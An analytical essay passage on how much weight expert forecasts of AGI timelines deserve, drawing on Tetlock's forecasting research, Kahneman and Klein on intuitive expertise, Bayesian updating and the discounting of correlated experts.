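Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events a 90% chance, and six of them happen. The usual measure of her accuracy is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The six events that happened each add 0.1² = 0.01, and the four that didn't each add 0.9² = 0.81. The total is 3.30, and dividing by ten gives a score of 0.33. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster would score 0.

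If she had said 60% every time, she would have scored 0.24. Even saying 50% every time, which takes no knowledge of the subject, would have scored 0.25, which is better than her confident forecasts scored.

Saying 60% every time is perfectly calibrated in this case, but it doesn't help anyone tell the six events from the other four. That takes a second skill, discrimination. Collins writes in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that the psychologist Philip Tetlock scored it separately. A forecaster might give five of the events an 80% chance and see four happen, then give the other five a 40% chance and see two happen. She is also perfectly calibrated, but she scores 0.20 because she knows something about which events are more likely.

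### Tetlock's political experts

In a study published in 2005, Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on questions such as whether a multi-ethnic state would hold together. In Knowledge at Wharton's interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he says that events the experts thought 90% likely happened only about 70% of the time. Anyone with that record on every event would have a Brier score (the mean squared error of their forecasts) of 0.25, the same as someone who always said 50%. According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, the average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing.

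Tetlock called experts who draw on many ideas foxes, and those who explain everything with one big idea hedgehogs. Foxes did better. *Expert Political Judgment* reports that after a surprise, foxes changed their probabilities by about 59% of the amount they should have, and hedgehogs by 19%. If the news should have taken an expert from 80% to 30%, a fox would have moved to about 50% and a hedgehog only to about 70%. Someone who thinks that more computing power settles the question of AGI is a hedgehog in this sense, and so is someone who thinks that neural networks can never reach AGI.

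People often cite Tetlock's earlier study as proof that expertise is worthless. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) argues that the study gave experts little reason to do their best, because Tetlock had promised them anonymity and there were no public winners or losers. From 2011 to 2013, his team competed in a tournament for the American intelligence agencies, with more than 200 questions and a running Brier score. Its forecasters showed very little overconfidence, about the same as weather forecasters. They weren't the experts from the earlier study, so we can't credit the whole improvement to the scoring, but Tetlock and his co-authors suspect that the risk to people's reputations helped.

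Most people who forecast AGI work under conditions closer to those of the 2005 study. Nobody will score a forecast of 2040 for years, and if 2040 passes without AGI, the forecaster can still say it is merely late. Tetlock and colleagues list this among the classic defences forecasters use when their predictions fail.

### When experts can learn from experience

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors in judgement, while Gary Klein studied experts who judge well. They expected to disagree when they compared their views in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, but they mostly agreed. They concluded that people develop reliable intuition only if the situation follows regular patterns and they get enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those patterns.

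Nurses in neonatal intensive care units could detect dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive. Infected babies show early signs, and the nurses had seen enough cases to learn them. A trader's hunch about a share deserves much less trust, because any public sign that the price will rise should already have raised it.

An expert can also be good at one task and poor at a closely related one. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than they predict hail. Kahneman thinks this partly explains overconfidence, since professionals who get good feedback on short-term judgements may feel just as sure about long-term ones, where the feedback is late, sparse and ambiguous. Their confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman was convinced he could tell which candidates would make good officers, and stayed convinced after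 statistics showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

AI researchers face the same problem. A researcher who forecasts ten benchmark scores each January can check them all in December, so after five years she has 50 results to learn from. She learns nothing from her AGI forecast until the date passes or AGI arrives. Even her benchmark forecasts depend on the trend continuing. Someone who had learned the pre-2024 trend perfectly would have underestimated progress in 2025.

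Armstrong and colleagues came to a similar view in 2014 by comparing AI timelines with a list of features that the psychologist James Shanteau had linked to good or poor expert judgement. They found only one clear point in the timelines' favour, that people expect some errors. AI Impacts cautioned a year later that it had not investigated how much these features matter. It also noted that experts predict some things very well, such as the outcomes of chemical reactions and the existence of the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists expected decades before they found it.

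This is a good reason to reject premise 6 as it stands. An AI researcher's forecast of AGI may be useful, but a researcher who is 95% sure of her predicted date hasn't shown that she deserves more trust than one who is 60% sure.

### How far an announcement should move a reader

Bayes' rule shows how much a forecast should change a reader's estimate. Suppose a reader gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving within ten years. She thinks there is an 80% chance that experts will announce "within ten years" if AGI is that close, and a 50% chance if it isn't. When the experts make that announcement, she multiplies 0.3 by 0.8 to get 0.24 for the case where they are right, and 0.7 by 0.5 to get 0.35 for the case where they are wrong. Her new probability is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.35), or about 41%.

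Such a definite-sounding announcement raises her estimate by only eleven points because these experts would often say the same thing if AGI were far away. If they said it only 10% of the time when AGI was far away, it would raise her estimate from 30% to 77%.

For the same reason, she would learn more if these enthusiastic experts did *not* make the announcement. Her probability would then fall to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.35), or about 15%, half of what it was.

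These percentages are invented, and the historical record can help estimate only the second. In the 1972 poll of computer scientists, just one of 63 expected human-level AI within ten years, while several of the field's founders had given early dates much more readily. An early date from an ordinary researcher may therefore be stronger evidence than one from a famous enthusiast, though a single poll can't establish the rate of false alarms. No one can estimate the first percentage, because there is no known case in which AGI really was ten years away.

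### Why a thousand experts may count as five

If ten experts make the announcement and each has independent evidence, each announcement multiplies the reader's odds by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. Together, the ten multiply her odds by about 110, which would take her from 30% to 98%. But if all ten formed their opinion by reading the same graph, the other nine tell her nothing that the first didn't, and she should stay at 41%.

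Real experts fall somewhere in between. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest version of their model, all *n* experts are equally accurate and the errors of any two have the same correlation ρ. The group is then worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

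independent experts. As *n* grows, this approaches 1/ρ and goes no higher.

If every expert's date for AGI contains a shared error and a personal one, ρ is the shared part of the variance. Suppose the shared error, which comes from the papers and assumptions they all rely on, is typically about 10 years, and the personal error is typically about 20. Then ρ is 10² / (10² + 20²), or 0.2. Ten such experts provide as much information as 3.6 independent ones, and the 1,580 researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey would provide as much as five. Averaging so many answers almost eliminates the personal errors but does not reduce the shared 10-year error.

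(Experts in this example disagree by decades, as AI researchers do. Disagreement shows that their errors aren't all shared, but it doesn't show that none are.)

*How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) describes the value of one more correlated expert as "usually very little". Surveying people with different information, such as roboticists, chip engineers and historians of technology, should therefore give better evidence about AGI than surveying another thousand authors from the same conferences.

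We don't know how strongly forecasters' errors about AGI dates are correlated, but there are signs that the correlation isn't small. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters erred in the same direction on all four AI results. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors. They still treat the move towards earlier dates in surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models as a stronger signal because they consider the methods independent. That seems too generous, since traders in prediction markets can read the surveys and the models before they bet.

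Shared evidence can also make the experts themselves too confident. Kahneman and Klein point out that people feel sure when their information is consistent, even if it is poor, so evidence that is "both redundant and flimsy" tends to produce overconfidence. A researcher who reads six articles based on the same METR graph may feel she has six reasons to expect AGI soon.

An average can be too cautious when experts have different evidence. If two people start at 50% and each reaches 70% for a separate reason, their average is 70%, but someone who knew both reasons would be at about 84%. Tetlock's team improved its forecasts considerably with a formula that pushed the averages towards 0% or 100%. Using the formula on AGI surveys would be risky because it helps only to the extent that people's reasons are separate.

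### Reasons to discount what experts say

Experts who sound certain get more attention. Tetlock describes a television producer choosing a guest who confidently predicts a coup in Saudi Arabia over one who explains why things will probably stay as they are. In his data, confident experts with a strong story were on average worse forecasters. The heads of AI companies have a further reason to sound certain, because they need to persuade investors.

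But an incentive to say something doesn't make it false. If a chief executive would say "soon" whether or not it was true, the two percentages in the Bayesian example are equal, and the reader should stay at 30% rather than go lower. The objection also hardly applies to anonymous surveys, where nobody gains an audience or an investor by giving an early date.

Optimists are more likely to go into AI, and AI Impacts guesses that this self-selection makes the dates in surveys of the field about two decades too early. This is a problem for anyone who takes the dates literally, but if the bias is constant, changes in the forecasts are still informative. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high will still show whether someone is losing weight. Some people may also have gone into AI because they noticed early that it was going to work.

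A third complaint is that experts can use vague wording to avoid being wrong, by later changing what they say they meant. Tetlock and his colleagues note that "might happen" can mean anything from a 10% to a 90% chance, so a person who said that AGI might arrive by 2030 can claim success whether or not it does. This is a fair reason to ignore such statements, but not forecasters who give probabilities and write down in advance what will count as the event happening.

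Every early prediction of human-level AI whose date has passed was too early. But those predictions came from different people, with different machines and hardly any data, and a predicted date can't prove too late until AI arrives. The history still makes it harder to decide which experts to believe. Armstrong and his co-authors argue that by any reasonable standard the Dartmouth group should have been more reliable than Dreyfus, who had no background in AI. The group had built working programs and knew computers from direct experience, yet Dreyfus was closer to the truth. One case doesn't show that credentials are useless, but it does show that they can mislead.

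### Reasons to trust them anyway

Laboratory staff know things that outsiders don't. METR's study of Anthropic surprised professional AI forecasters, mostly because it drew on data they had never seen. Sarma and colleagues say that the most informative evidence about AI's role in AI research, such as internal productivity figures and records of code changes, belongs to the laboratories. They add that the public gets its information largely from researchers with an incentive to emphasise AI's contribution.

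This private knowledge is most useful for short-term forecasts. Someone who has used an unreleased model for three months has an advantage in forecasting next year's benchmark scores, but much less of one in judging how hard it will be to build the last ability AI lacks, since nobody has built it.

Another argument for trusting the experts is that most surveyed groups have recently underestimated AI progress, so their forecasts can hardly be hype. This is a good defence of the surveyed researchers, who were never confident that AGI was near. It doesn't apply to the well-known individuals whose confidence impresses the public most, because they mostly overestimated progress.

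The best argument for trusting expert forecasts is that they now rest more on measured trends than on intuition. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared experts' judgement with simple formulas. The formulas did better in 63 and about equally well in 65, and the experts did better in 8. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament also failed to beat a simple extension of the trend.

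A trend can also make disagreements about the threshold matter less. If the length of task that leading models can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, starting from about a working week, they will reach tasks that take a working year in about 20 months and tasks that take a 40-year career in about 40 months. Two forecasters whose thresholds differ by a factor of 40 would then disagree by less than two years about when models will reach them.

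Turning the trend into a date for AGI still takes judgement, because the forecaster has to assume that the trend will last and that doing very long tasks with clear instructions amounts to AGI. Armstrong and his co-authors made the same point about Moore's Law. It may predict when computers will reach a certain speed, but we still have to trust the expert who says this speed will be enough. Kahneman and Klein also say that a formula needs stable conditions and a body of similar cases, but AGI has no similar cases.

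The trend is more trustworthy if AGI needs only what Armstrong and colleagues call grind, meaning steady work and money, than if it needs a new insight. Confident forecasts can help bring about the grind. Gordon Moore said his law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" because every chip company knew it would fall behind if it didn't match the predicted pace. Forecasts of AGI may attract money and talent in the same way, but they can't guarantee an insight. Armstrong's example of an insight that nobody could schedule was the proof of a famous mathematical conjecture. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof holds up, that example will look weaker, because a company will have solved a problem of this kind by training a model.

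### From benchmark scores to AGI

Experts' underestimates of progress on benchmarks imply that AGI is nearer than they say only if the abilities AGI still lacks are also arriving faster than they expected. Some people draw that conclusion from the underestimates alone.

Suppose that in 2022 a researcher expected AI to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and to reach AGI in 2046. The gold came in 2025, after three years instead of eight. If progress on everything AGI requires is faster than she expected by the same factor, AGI will take nine years instead of 24 and arrive in 2031. But perhaps her date for AGI depended on something else, such as robots that can work safely in an unfamiliar kitchen. If progress on those robots is no faster than she expected, her date should stay at 2046. She can't determine which case she is in from the Olympiad result, because it is the same in both.

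The extra premise has some support. A general-purpose model that improves at mathematics usually improves on other tests too, which is why Epoch can summarise so many benchmarks in one index. If AI speeds up AI research, it might also speed up work on whatever is still missing.

In 2016, researchers underestimated how quickly AI would progress in mathematics but overestimated how soon it would be able to fold laundry. Sarma and colleagues note that a system better than people in 80% of fields could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%. Benchmarks mostly cover things that are easy to test, so they may well be least informative about that remaining 20%.

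Experts have also had time to correct themselves. AI Impacts' combined date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2042 between the 2022 and 2024 surveys, so a reader who moves the 2042 date earlier because of errors made in 2022 may be correcting for the same errors twice. The experts may still have corrected too little, since underreacting to news caused more error than overreacting in the intelligence tournament. A somewhat earlier date than theirs may therefore be reasonable, but we can't determine how much earlier from the benchmark errors.

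The Forecasting Research Institute may be able to test part of this when the next large group of questions from its 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. It plans to check whether the most accurate forecasters over three years are also the most accurate over eight. If they are, a good record of forecasting benchmarks will become a better reason to trust someone's longer forecasts, although many AGI forecasts cover periods much longer than eight years.
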